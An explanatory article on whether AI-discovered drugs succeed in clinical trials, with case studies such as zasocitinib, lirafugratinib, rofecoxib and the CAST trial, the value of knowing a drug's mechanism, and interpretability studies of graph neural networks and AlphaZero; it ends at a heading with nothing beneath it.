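AI-derived drugs seem to get through phase 1 more often than other drugs, but nobody has shown that they do better in phase 2, and very few have reached phase 3. The main results of rentosertib's phase 3 trial are not due until October 2029. The evidence so far is counts of all the AI-derived drugs in trials, plus a few individual drugs that have gone further or failed.

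### Success rates so far

The best-known figures come from a 2024 analysis by Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Meier, Markey and van Langen present it as a first analysis of the pipelines of "AI-native" biotech companies, those built around AI, in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* BCG's researchers found 75 AI-discovered molecules that had entered trials since 2015. Of those that finished phase 1, 80 to 90% succeeded, as did about 40% of those that finished phase 2. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* compares this with historical rates of 40 to 65% in phase 1 and about 40% in phase 2.

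Only ten phase 2 trials of AI-designed drugs had finished, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. Four succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. If the true rate were 29%, a common estimate for the industry, four or more of the ten would succeed about a third of the time.

By 2026 there were more drugs to count. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports an analysis that Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues presented to the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*. They counted 117 treatments from 63 companies. Sixty of the treatments had completed phase 1 and eight had completed phase 2. Nearly half had yet to finish phase 1, so the 6.8% that had completed phase 2 is not a success rate.

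Another analysis, in *Cancer Treatment Reviews*, does give success rates for 129 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials by 1 March 2026. According to Live Trading News' *AI is finding drugs faster*, the rates were 77.8% in phase 1 and 19.5% in phase 2, and only five of the drugs had reached phase 3.

| | Phase 1 success | Phase 2 success | Share that would pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-derived drugs, BCG (2024) | 80–90% | about 40% | 32–36% |
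| AI-derived drugs, Cancer Treatment Reviews (2026) | 77.8% | 19.5% | 15% |
| All drugs, industry figures in Live Trading News | 52% | 29% | 15% |
| All drugs, FDA | about 70% | 33% | 23% |

On the 2026 figures, about 78 of every 100 AI-derived drugs that enter phase 1 would pass it, and 15 would also pass phase 2. On the industry figures, 52 of every 100 ordinary drugs would pass phase 1, and 15 would also pass phase 2. On these figures, AI-derived drugs fail as often as others through phase 2, but more of them fail in phase 2, when trials cost more. But the result depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with the FDA's figures, the AI-derived drugs in the 2026 analysis do worse than average, while those in BCG's analysis do better.

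Cancer drugs also made up 57.3% of the 129. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts their chance of getting through all three phases at less than 5%, compared with 6 to 8% for drugs in general, so an average across all diseases is too demanding a standard for this group.

A fairer comparison would use similar companies over the same period. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes one by the research arm of a health data company. Over the latest three years, AI-enabled drugs from small biotech companies had a 75% success rate in phase 1, substantially higher than the rate for other drugs from companies of the same size. In phase 2, the two groups did about equally well. Roland argues that if AI were only helping weak drugs pass phase 1, AI-enabled drugs would fail more often in phase 2, and they didn't.

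This is the best evidence that AI helps, though the group is small and there were too few phase 3 results to analyse. The two sets of drugs may also have differed in risk from the start. Most of the AI-enabled drugs came from programs that used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* summarises an objection from Andreas Bender and colleagues, who think this could explain the phase 1 results. Established biology and chemistry are less likely to cause safety problems, whoever designs the molecule.

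*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* argues that phase 1 tests the molecule, while phase 2 tests whether acting on its target treats the disease. If a model is good at designing molecules that dissolve well, stay in the blood and avoid obvious toxicity, those molecules should do well in phase 1 even if they act on the wrong target.

The way outcomes are counted can also distort the success rates. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that many of the outcomes in BCG's analysis came from the companies' own announcements, and companies tend to announce successes more promptly than failures. Unfinished trials add uncertainty. The consultancy Oliver Wyman, cited by Live Trading News, reports that 45% of AI-enabled programs progressed from phase 2, but about half of its 46 programs were unfinished. If the 45% refers to the roughly 23 that had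 finished, about ten succeeded, and the final rate for all 46 could be anywhere from 22%, if all the others fail, to 72%, if they all succeed.

### Early signals that did not last

Recursion, a company in Utah, developed REC-994 for cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain. REC-994 was an existing compound, not one designed by a computer. A computer analysed microscope images of cells lacking a gene involved in the disease, and researchers used the results to find compounds that made the cells look healthier.

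IntuitionLabs reports that in a phase 2 trial, lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% of patients on placebo. The difference was promising, but the placebo result shows that lesions often shrink without treatment. With 20 patients in each group, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the 22-point difference would run from about −7 to 51 points. Recursion ended the program in May 2025. Live Trading News reports that the longer-term results were indistinguishable from the natural course of the disease, and *AI in Drug Discovery* calls the drug's efficacy limited.

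Verge Genomics used its AI platform, CONVERGE, to choose a target for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. CONVERGE analysed data from human tissue and identified the enzyme PIKfyve, which the company's drug VRG50635 blocks. The drug missed its main efficacy endpoint in a phase 1b trial, a small early trial in patients. That endpoint was the blood level of neurofilament light chain, a protein that damaged nerve cells release. IntuitionLabs reports that the level rose when it should have fallen. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists the drug among the field's high-profile setbacks.

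BenevolentAI had a similar failure with BEN-2293, an eczema cream. The company's AI had proposed the drug's target from a large network of facts about genes, drugs and diseases. In a 28-day trial with 91 adults, the drug met its safety endpoint but did not reduce itching or inflammation enough to meet its efficacy endpoints.

VRG50635 and BEN-2293 failed quickly. A drug that looks good in a short trial but worse in a longer one can do more damage. Pamufetinib, a lung-fibrosis drug that its developers do not present as AI-designed, is a well-documented example.

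### Pamufetinib after week 16

Like rentosertib, pamufetinib is a pill that blocks kinases. In an early trial without a comparison group, it seemed to slow the loss of lung capacity. *Pamufetinib (TAS-115) for chronic fibrosing interstitial lung diseases with a progressive phenotype* (Okuda, Nishioka and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at 41 sites in Japan, in 243 patients whose lungs were getting worse despite treatment with nintedanib or pirfenidone. The investigators randomly assigned them to switch to one of two doses of pamufetinib or stay on their existing drug for 26 weeks.

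Until week 10, the higher dose limited the decline in forced vital capacity (FVC), as it had in the earlier trial. After week 16 the trend reversed, and by week 26 patients on that dose had lost more lung capacity than those who stayed on their old drug.

| | Pamufetinib 100 mg | Pamufetinib 50 mg | Existing drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in FVC over 26 weeks, all patients | −158 mL | −96 mL | −64 mL |
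| Patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | −101 mL | −86 mL | −64 mL |
| Patients with other scarring lung diseases | −351 mL | −154 mL | −107 mL |
| Patients with an acute exacerbation | 12.8% | 9.6% | 3.8% |

The same rough method used for rentosertib gives a difference of −94 millilitres between the higher dose and the existing drugs, with a 95% interval from about −164 to −24, so the overall result is unlikely to be due to chance. But most of the harm was in patients with diseases other than idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Among those with that disease, the difference was −37 millilitres, with an interval from about −124 to 51, so the drug may have had little effect on them.

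Acute exacerbations, which are sudden and often fatal worsenings of the disease, were also more common on pamufetinib. The investigators had excluded anyone with a history of one. Okuda and colleagues suspect that the drug did harm by blocking MET, a kinase that helps the lungs repair themselves. Stopping the old drugs may have caused the harm instead, but they consider this less likely because patients who made the same switch in the earlier trial had shown no sign of harm at three months. That trial was too short to rule it out, since the harm in the later trial also took more than three months to appear.

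A 12-week trial like rentosertib's phase 2a would have ended just before the reversal, although rentosertib's patients did not face the same risk from switching drugs. Researchers had proposed using the change in FVC over three months as an endpoint to speed up lung fibrosis trials. Okuda and colleagues think their result "may sound an alarm" about such short trials.

### Has the FDA approved an AI-discovered drug?

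Whether the FDA has approved an AI-discovered drug depends on what counts as one. On 23 September 2026 it approved lirafugratinib for some patients with cholangiocarcinoma, a cancer of the bile ducts. Relay Therapeutics discovered the molecule with a platform that combines computation and laboratory experiments. Yet AIAIAI.FYI's *Drugs discovered or designed with AI, tracked in the clinic*, last checked in November, states that the FDA has not approved any AI-discovered drug and names zasocitinib as the closest.

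"AI-discovered" has no legal definition. IntuitionLabs notes that companies use the term both for drugs like rentosertib, where AI helped find the target and the molecule, and for drugs where AI sped up one step of an ordinary search. With so few trials, the choice of definition can easily change the success rate. If four of ten drugs succeed, the rate is 40%, but if two of those four don't count as AI-discovered, it falls to two of eight, or 25%.

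Credit and blame can also shift between companies. DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, entered human trials in January 2020 and is usually considered the first AI-designed drug to do so. Its developer, Sumitomo, dropped it two years later because it had not met the trial's criteria. The head of Exscientia, the AI company involved, then pointed out that Exscientia had only designed the molecule and that Sumitomo had made the clinical decisions.

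#### Lirafugratinib

Lirafugratinib blocks FGFR2, a protein that drives some bile-duct cancers when its gene fuses with another. FGFR2 closely resembles other proteins in the same family, and blocking those causes side effects. Relay's scientists simulated how the proteins move, found a difference between them, and designed a molecule that exploits it. The simulations are physics calculations, which people can follow more easily than the workings of a neural network. Relay also uses machine-learning models that learn from each round of design.

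Tumours shrank enough to count as a response in 46% of the 116 patients (95% interval about 37 to 55%). The trial had a single arm, meaning that every patient received the drug. Advanced bile-duct tumours seldom shrink without treatment, so the drug is almost certainly responsible for a response rate this high. A single-arm trial would prove little in lung fibrosis, because that disease progresses unevenly.

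But tumour shrinkage is a surrogate endpoint here. A response may not last, and without a comparison group the trial can't show whether patients live longer on the drug, or by how much. The lack of a comparison group also makes side effects harder to identify, because people with advanced cancer have many symptoms anyway.

#### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib has much stronger evidence. It is a pill for plaque psoriasis, which causes itchy, scaly patches of skin, and it blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on immune signals. Nimbus Therapeutics developed it with the software company Schrödinger, using physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Takeda later bought the drug for $4 billion.

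The trade press often describes the drug as AI-designed, as in BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. But according to AIAIAI.FYI, Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use" for a compound the company identified in 2020.

Takeda (2026) compared zasocitinib with placebo and with apremilast, an existing pill, in two randomised double-blind phase 3 trials. The trials had 693 and 1,108 participants in 21 countries.

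| Result at week 16 | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin, first trial | 71.4% | 32.1% | 10.7% |
| Clear or almost clear skin, second trial | 69.2% | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Any side effect or other medical problem, both trials | 62.1% | 50.5% | 46.9% |
| Serious medical problem, both trials | 3.0% | 1.5% | under 1% |

A difference of almost 60 percentage points from placebo, repeated in a second trial of this size, is too large to plausibly be due to chance. In a later trial, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of more than 2.5 times as many patients as Sotyktu, an approved drug that blocks the same enzyme. The FDA expects to decide on zasocitinib in the first quarter of 2027.

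Serious medical problems were more common on zasocitinib than in either comparison group, though Takeda describes the drug as generally well tolerated and reports no new safety signals. Not every medical problem during a trial is caused by the drug, and 16 weeks is too short to show whether the difference would last.

The benefit seems to last. Among patients who had responded by week 40 and stayed on the drug, more than 90% still had a response at week 60. That figure excludes patients who had not responded or had stopped treatment, so it doesn't show that 90% of all patients do well for more than a year.

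Zasocitinib and lirafugratinib both act on targets already known to matter in the disease, so computation was needed only to find the molecule. AI proposed the targets of VRG50635 and BEN-2293, and both drugs failed. Four drugs picked for being well known cannot establish a pattern, but they fit the view that AI has so far been better at designing molecules than at choosing targets. Rentosertib will be a more interesting test than zasocitinib because its target was new to lung fibrosis.

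### What a successful phase 3 trial leaves unobserved

Even a large phase 3 program can miss rare reactions. Takeda is following about 2,100 people on zasocitinib in a separate study, some for up to 156 weeks. If none of them had a particular reaction, the 3/n bound would rule out only rates above about 1 in 700. A reaction that affects 1 in 10,000 people could go unseen, and it would harm 100 people if a million took the drug.

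Three years is also short for a disease that people may treat for decades. Everyone in the long study knows they are taking zasocitinib, and there is no placebo group, so if some of them have heart attacks, investigators will have to use other data to judge whether the number is unusual.

Trials also leave out many of the people who will later take the drug. Besides patients with a past exacerbation, the pamufetinib trial excluded those with severe high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs or less than half of their expected lung capacity. These precautions were reasonable, but sicker patients often have the greatest need for a new drug.

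#### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, shows how much can be missed in trials before approval. The FDA approved it in 1999 for arthritis and acute pain. Its mechanism was well understood. It blocked COX-2, an enzyme involved in pain and inflammation, while largely sparing a related enzyme that protects the stomach. About 5,000 people took it in the trials before approval, and the data showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes.

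The first strong warning came in 2000, from a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients. Heart attacks were several times as common in patients taking rofecoxib as in those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Because the trial had no placebo group, rofecoxib might have caused heart attacks or naproxen might have prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation.

The answer came from a trial testing a new use for rofecoxib, preventing bowel polyps. Merck gave either the drug or a placebo to 2,586 people for up to three years. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred in 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo, or 1.50 events per 100 patient-years compared with 0.78, so the drug roughly doubled the risk. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after tens of millions of people had taken it.

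Merck at first reported that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment. A later correction weakened the statistical evidence for that delay, so the harm may have started earlier but caused too few events to detect. Either would explain why shorter trials missed it.

The rule of three doesn't help much with this kind of harm, because heart attacks happen without the drug too. Investigators have to detect an increase in a common event, which takes many more patients than seeing one case of a distinctive reaction. At the rates in the polyp trial, a one-year trial would need about 3,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial will have about 320 patients in total.

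#### Monitoring after approval

Once a drug is on the market, doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to regulators. These reports work best for reactions that are rare in people who do not take the drug, such as sudden liver failure in a healthy young adult. They work badly for heart attacks, because a doctor whose 70-year-old patient has one may see no reason to suspect a painkiller. Regulators also don't know how many cases go unreported, so they can't reliably calculate how often a side effect occurs.

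Medical records cover far more people than trials do, including the old and the very ill. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues studied records from Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, for about 1.4 million people who had taken painkillers of this type. People taking standard doses of rofecoxib had about one and a half times the risk of serious heart disease of people taking celecoxib, a similar drug. At higher doses of rofecoxib, the risk was about three and a half times that of people taking celecoxib.

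Those patients weren't randomly assigned to their drugs, so doctors may have given rofecoxib to people who were already more likely to have heart attacks. Researchers can adjust only for differences that appear in the records. Comparing two similar painkillers reduces this problem, since the patients have similar complaints, but doesn't remove it. When the question is important enough, regulators can require a company to run another randomised trial after approval, with more patients, longer treatment or people whom the earlier trials excluded.

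## What does knowing the mechanism add?

Doctors understood how rofecoxib relieved pain, but it took a three-year trial to show that it caused heart attacks. Metformin has helped people with type 2 diabetes for decades, yet *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* notes that scientists are still unsure how it works. Knowing the mechanism is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good drug. It is mainly useful for predicting what will happen outside the verification range, and those predictions are only as reliable as the evidence for the mechanism.

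### How many drugs have no known mechanism?

The FDA does not require a company to know how its drug works. *A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets* (Santos, Ursu et al., 2017) reviewed 1,669 drugs, nearly all of them approved in the United States before June 2015. It identified an efficacy target, the molecule that a drug binds to and that is responsible for its benefit, for 1,578 of them. It found none for the other 91, or about 5%.

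The share is a little higher among recent American approvals. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, classified the mechanism as unclear for 49 of the 583 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023, or 8.4%. For the EMA, the figure was 12 of 424, or 2.8%. Much of the gap comes from 185 drugs that only the FDA approved, which include 32 of the 49 with unclear mechanisms.

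An older, often repeated estimate is that 7% of approved drugs have no known target and up to 18% have no well-defined mechanism. Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues suspected that this was too high (*Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, 2012). They started with 78 approved drugs with no target in a standard database. They used a program to compare each drug's structure with molecules known to bind to any of 2,500 targets, then searched the literature. For most of the drugs, they found a sensible target already published. After a further database update, only 13 drugs were left without one.

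The accepted mechanism can also be wrong. Pharmacologists believed that benzquinamide, a drug for nausea, worked by blocking histamine and muscarinic receptors. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues found no direct evidence for this in the literature, and when they tested the drug, it had almost no effect on either kind. It did bind to dopamine receptors, an established target for anti-nausea drugs.

All these counts require only a known target, which is just the first step of an explanation. Antipsychotics block a dopamine receptor, but they also bind to several other receptors, and nobody has shown whether those contribute to the benefit. The American label for dronedarone, a heart-rhythm drug approved in 2009, gives its mechanism as "unknown". Santos and colleagues found that one database listed a single target for the drug while another listed 18 proteins.

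### Predicting what nobody has tried

Outside the verification range, where past outcomes are no guide, a mechanism can supply a reason to expect one result rather than another.

Cloperastine, a cough medicine that also makes people drowsy, shows how this works for doses and drug combinations. The share of a receptor that a drug occupies is roughly

share occupied = C / (C + K)

where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of the receptors. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues measured a K of 3.8 nanomolar for the histamine receptor that causes the drowsiness. For the sigma-1 receptor, which they think may explain the effect on coughing, K was 20 nanomolar. At a concentration of 20 nanomolar, the drug therefore occupies half of the sigma-1 receptors and 84% of the histamine receptors.

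If cloperastine relieves cough by binding to sigma-1, lowering the dose will not remove the drowsiness while keeping the benefit, because at any dose the drug occupies more of the histamine receptors than of the sigma-1 receptors. A chemist who wanted a better cough medicine would look for a molecule that binds to sigma-1 but not to the histamine receptor. Even without a trial of the combination, doctors can also expect more drowsiness if a patient takes cloperastine with clemastine, an antihistamine that blocks the same histamine receptor.

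These predictions could still fail. A drug can occupy a receptor without producing an effect, and sigma-1's link to coughing is much less certain than histamine's link to drowsiness.

A mechanism can also suggest which patients will benefit. Vandetanib blocks RET, a protein whose gene is mutated in many people with medullary thyroid cancer, which suggests that the drug should help patients with the mutation. It might also help patients without the mutation, because it blocks proteins in connected signalling pathways too. Santos and colleagues write that the importance of a single target usually becomes certain only when regulators approve a drug together with a test for the patients it suits.

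In interviews for *Assessing the credibility of a drug's effects*, members of the Dutch drug agency said they found trial results more convincing when they believed in the underlying mechanism, and less convincing when the results did not fit it. This is reasonable if the mechanism is well supported, but a merely plausible mechanism can make weak data look strong.

### Genetic evidence for a target

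Researchers can use human genetics to test part of a mechanism before any drug exists. Being born with a less active version of a gene is much like taking a weak drug against the gene's protein from birth. If people with that version get a disease less often, blocking the protein might prevent or treat the disease.

Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, measured how much this kind of evidence is worth. They took 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease from a commercial database of drug development and compared them with 81,939 known links between a human gene and a trait. A pair had genetic support if the target's gene was linked to the same disease or a very similar one, which was true of 2,166 pairs (7.3%).

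Among the pairs that reached phase 1, those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to lead to a drug on the market. Minikel and colleagues put the success rate for all clinical programmes at about 10%. If about 7% of programmes in trials have genetic support, the success rates would be roughly 23% with it and 9% without, so most genetically supported programmes would still fail.

The advantage was greatest in phases 2 and 3, where the choice of target matters most, and smallest in phase 1. The ratio was above 3 for diseases of the blood, metabolism, lungs and hormones, but no higher than 2 in 6 of the 17 fields.

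The quality of the genetic evidence mattered more than the size of the genetic effect. For inherited diseases with a clear genetic cause, the ratio was 3.7. Most other genetic links come from genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of large numbers of people to find variants more common in those with a disease. These studies identify a stretch of DNA, and researchers must then work out which nearby gene is responsible. Drugs did better when researchers were more confident about the gene. Variants with small effects on the disease pointed to successful targets about as well as variants with large effects.

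The analysis shows that successful targets tend to have genetic support, but most of this support was found after the drug programmes had begun. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* therefore cautions that it is less clear how much a company gains by choosing targets for their genetic support. For example, knowing that a drug works could influence which of several nearby genes researchers credit with a variant's effect.

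Some evidence goes against that worry. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved*, found that when the causal gene was clear, genetic support more than doubled the chance of approval. For inherited single-gene diseases, this also held when they used only earlier genetic evidence to predict later approvals. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* found that trials that stopped early were less likely to have genetic support (odds ratio 0.73).

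Genetic support is much more useful for sorting existing drug targets than for finding new ones. In type 2 diabetes, marketed drugs target 4 of the 19 genes behind rare inherited forms. They target only one more among the 217 genes that genome-wide studies had linked to the disease before 2020, and two of the 645 linked since then.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors seemed to know a mechanism by which drugs could prevent deaths after a heart attack. A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system, and the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, then produce extra beats. These can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping and the patient dies within minutes. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so they should have saved lives.

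The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the trial enrolled 1,498 patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour. The investigators gave 755 of them encainide or flecainide and 743 a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months, because those on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were 3.6 times as common.

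The drugs did suppress the extra beats, so the first half of the mechanism was right. The mistake was to assume that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. Extra beats were a surrogate endpoint, which is only as reliable as the mechanism connecting it to the outcome patients care about. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that investigators tested a third drug, moricizine, in a second trial and stopped that trial in 1992 for similar reasons.

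Safety data from the first half of the 1980s had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes an earlier trial of lorcainide, another anti-arrhythmic drug, in patients with suspected heart attacks. Within six weeks, 9 of the 48 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo. Among the survivors whose heartbeats the researchers could record, severe rhythm disturbances affected 8% of the lorcainide group and 38% of the placebo group. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic drug. It was effective by the surrogate endpoint of rhythm disturbances, but counting these only in survivors leaves out the patients whom the drug may have killed.

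Philosophers of medicine often use CAST to argue that doctors should trust trials over mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* describes Jeremy Howick's version of this argument and Bennett Holman's objection to it. Holman blames the episode largely on the drug industry's financial influence over the research, and concludes that it gives too little reason to rank trials above mechanisms. His objection fairly explains why so many doctors believed in the drugs. But an honest researcher could also have wrongly inferred that reducing extra beats would reduce deaths, and only a comparison of deaths could have corrected that mistake.

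Guidelines later extended the warning against flecainide to people with other structural heart diseases, including thickened or weakened heart muscle, whom CAST had not studied. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that this went well beyond the evidence. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the excess deaths to scar tissue and to areas of the heart that still had a poor blood supply, when few patients had operations to restore blood flow. If so, the drug might be safer in patients with neither problem.

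This is another plausible mechanism, and it isn't enough on its own to justify treating those patients. But researchers can use it to decide which trial to run and which patients to enrol. Like a successful trial, CAST can't show by itself how far its result applies.

### AI discoveries explained afterwards

Halicin is an antibiotic that a neural network found with no information about mechanisms. According to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatrics*, Jonathan Stokes and colleagues trained the network on 2,335 molecules with known effects on the growth of the bacterium *E. coli*. They then used it to score other molecules. One of the highest-scoring was halicin, an existing compound that chemists had developed to block a human enzyme. It looked quite unlike ordinary antibiotics, but it killed a wide range of bacteria in the laboratory and cured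 infections in mice.

The researchers worked out the mechanism only after they knew that halicin killed bacteria. *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs* describes halicin as killing bacteria in a new way, by breaking down the difference in acidity across their membrane, which they use as a source of energy. Because many bacteria depend on this difference, the mechanism helps explain why halicin works against such varied species.

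Halicin is weak against drug-resistant *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, according to *In Vivo Effect of Halicin on Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus-Infected Caenorhabditis elegans*. This may be because the species is good at keeping drugs out. The mechanism is what halicin does once it reaches the membrane, so predicting its effect on a new species also requires assuming that enough of it gets there.

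AI's role with enterololin was to help explain how the drug works. *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials* reports that Stokes's laboratory tested about 11,000 molecules on a type of *E. coli* that often lives in the gut of people with inflammatory bowel disease, then filtered the results by size and chemical properties. Enterololin, another existing compound, came out of this search. A neural network that predicts how molecules fit against proteins then suggested that enterololin blocks the machinery bacteria use to move certain proteins to their outer membrane. The researchers tested this hypothesis, for instance by growing resistant bacteria and looking for the mutations that protected them. They did not need to understand how the network reached its suggestion, because the experiments could check it.

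#### Did baricitinib work for the reason proposed?

Baricitinib was already a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis when the COVID-19 pandemic began. In early 2020 researchers used BenevolentAI's database and algorithms to search for existing drugs that might help. They proposed baricitinib because they expected it to block AAK1, an enzyme that helps viruses enter cells. Laboratory tests confirmed that it binds tightly to AAK1, occupying half the enzyme at a concentration of 8.2 nanomolar, according to *Recent progress in discovery of novel AAK1 inhibitors*.

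In a randomised trial reported in *Mechanism of Action of Small-Molecule Agents in Ongoing Clinical Trials for SARS-CoV-2*, 8% of hospital patients on baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 13% on placebo. The drug prevented about one death for every 20 patients treated.

But baricitinib also blocks JAK1 and JAK2, enzymes that pass on inflammatory signals, which is why it helps in arthritis. In severe COVID-19, the patient's own inflammation causes much of the damage. The trial compared baricitinib with placebo, so it can't separate the two effects.

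Other evidence suggests that baricitinib helps by reducing inflammation. In an earlier trial that combined it with the antiviral drug remdesivir, the benefit was greatest in patients who needed high-flow oxygen or a breathing mask. *The 15-Months Clinical Experience of SARS-CoV-2* gives their average recovery time as 10 days on the combination and 18 on remdesivir alone. A drug that works by keeping the virus out of cells should help most early on, before patients become so ill. Dexamethasone, a steroid that suppresses inflammation without blocking AAK1, also reduced deaths in patients who needed oxygen.

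The search may therefore have found the right drug partly for the wrong reason. The researchers still deserve some credit, because they originally proposed that baricitinib might reduce both viral entry and inflammation, as *Associations between immune-suppressive and stimulating drugs and novel COVID-19* summarises. But doctors already knew about the drug's anti-inflammatory effect.

Why baricitinib worked makes no difference to the patients in the trial, but it affects how doctors should use the drug from now on. If it mainly blocks viral entry, doctors should try it early in the illness and perhaps against other viruses that enter cells in the same way. If it mainly reduces inflammation, they should reserve it for severe cases, because suppressing the immune system too early could help the virus. Without knowing the mechanism, BenevolentAI's users also can't judge from the trial's success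 how far to trust the next prediction about AAK1.

### What had the network learned?

Knowing how the model works may show whether it is likely to keep succeeding with new kinds of molecules, but it can't show how a molecule acts in the body.

Many drug researchers use graph neural networks to predict how strongly a molecule will bind to a protein. The network receives the molecule, the protein and the contacts between them as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. A University of Bonn study, *Learning characteristics of graph neural networks predicting protein–ligand affinities* (Mastropietro, Pasculli and Bajorath, 2023), tested whether six designs of these networks learn which contacts make for strong binding. The researchers used a standard collection of known structures and a method related to SHAP to estimate how much each line in the graph contributed to a prediction.

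The networks relied heavily on molecules memorized from training. Roughly, if a new molecule resembled one that bound strongly, they predicted strong binding, and how it fitted the protein mattered much less. Some network designs did make more use of the contacts between the molecule and the protein when they predicted very strong binding, so the networks were not relying on memorization alone.

An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this. If the test molecules resemble the training molecules, a network that has memorized its training data may score as well as one that has learned some physics. Their scores would differ on molecules unlike any in the training data, which are often the ones a company hopes AI will help it find. Here, examining how the model makes its predictions reveals where the test results are likely to stop applying, before anyone has seen the model fail there.

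### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Inspecting a model can also reveal ideas worth learning. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract new chess ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to some of the world's best players.

They treated a concept as a direction inside the network. For any position, the network produces a long list of internal numbers, z. Schut and colleagues took a line of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen and compared it with lines that it had rejected. They then looked for a list of weights, v, such that

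v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step along the lines. The product v · z adds up the internal numbers after multiplying each by its weight, so it measures how strongly the concept is present. Many different v might satisfy the condition, and the researchers took the one with the smallest total weight, which sets most of the weights to zero and keeps the concept simple.

To filter the candidate concepts, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then checked whether it chose AlphaZero's move more often in new positions of the same kind. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. They also removed more than a quarter of the rest, which were probably not new to people because they fitted positions from human games at least as well as positions from AlphaZero's own games.

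Four grandmasters took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and Gukesh Dommaraju, who became world champion the following year. Each first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions covering three or four concepts. They next studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, and then tried new positions covering the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Positions in each test |
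|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

In one position, a grandmaster wanted to place a bishop on its natural square immediately. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, to provoke a pawn move that weakened the defences around Black's king, and then retreated it to the natural square. In some lines, this weakness justified sacrificing the queen. The grandmaster called the idea "clever". Before the lesson on this concept, the grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's four moves, and afterwards found two of four.

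All four players improved, but the evidence is weak. The percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. If we treat every answer as independent, the 95% interval for the improvement is about 3 to 39 percentage points. Without the first grandmaster, who had no correct answers before the lesson, it is about −6 to 36 points.

The study also had no control group of players who practised without learning the concepts. The second test used new positions, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty may have varied. The players might also have picked up a general feel for AlphaZero's style, since a "correct" answer meant AlphaZero's own move. A better design would have given half the players random positions from AlphaZero's games to study, though finding enough grandmasters would have been harder. The researchers made this comparison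 when they taught the concepts to another network, and the random positions helped much less.

Even a larger improvement would not prove that the grandmasters had learned how AlphaZero computes its moves. They learned from moves and calculations, and their comments discuss why the moves work on the board, which is the output's mechanism. The study searched the model's process for ideas, but the players received an explanation of chess, which they could check for themselves.

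### Why an explanation of a model needs testing

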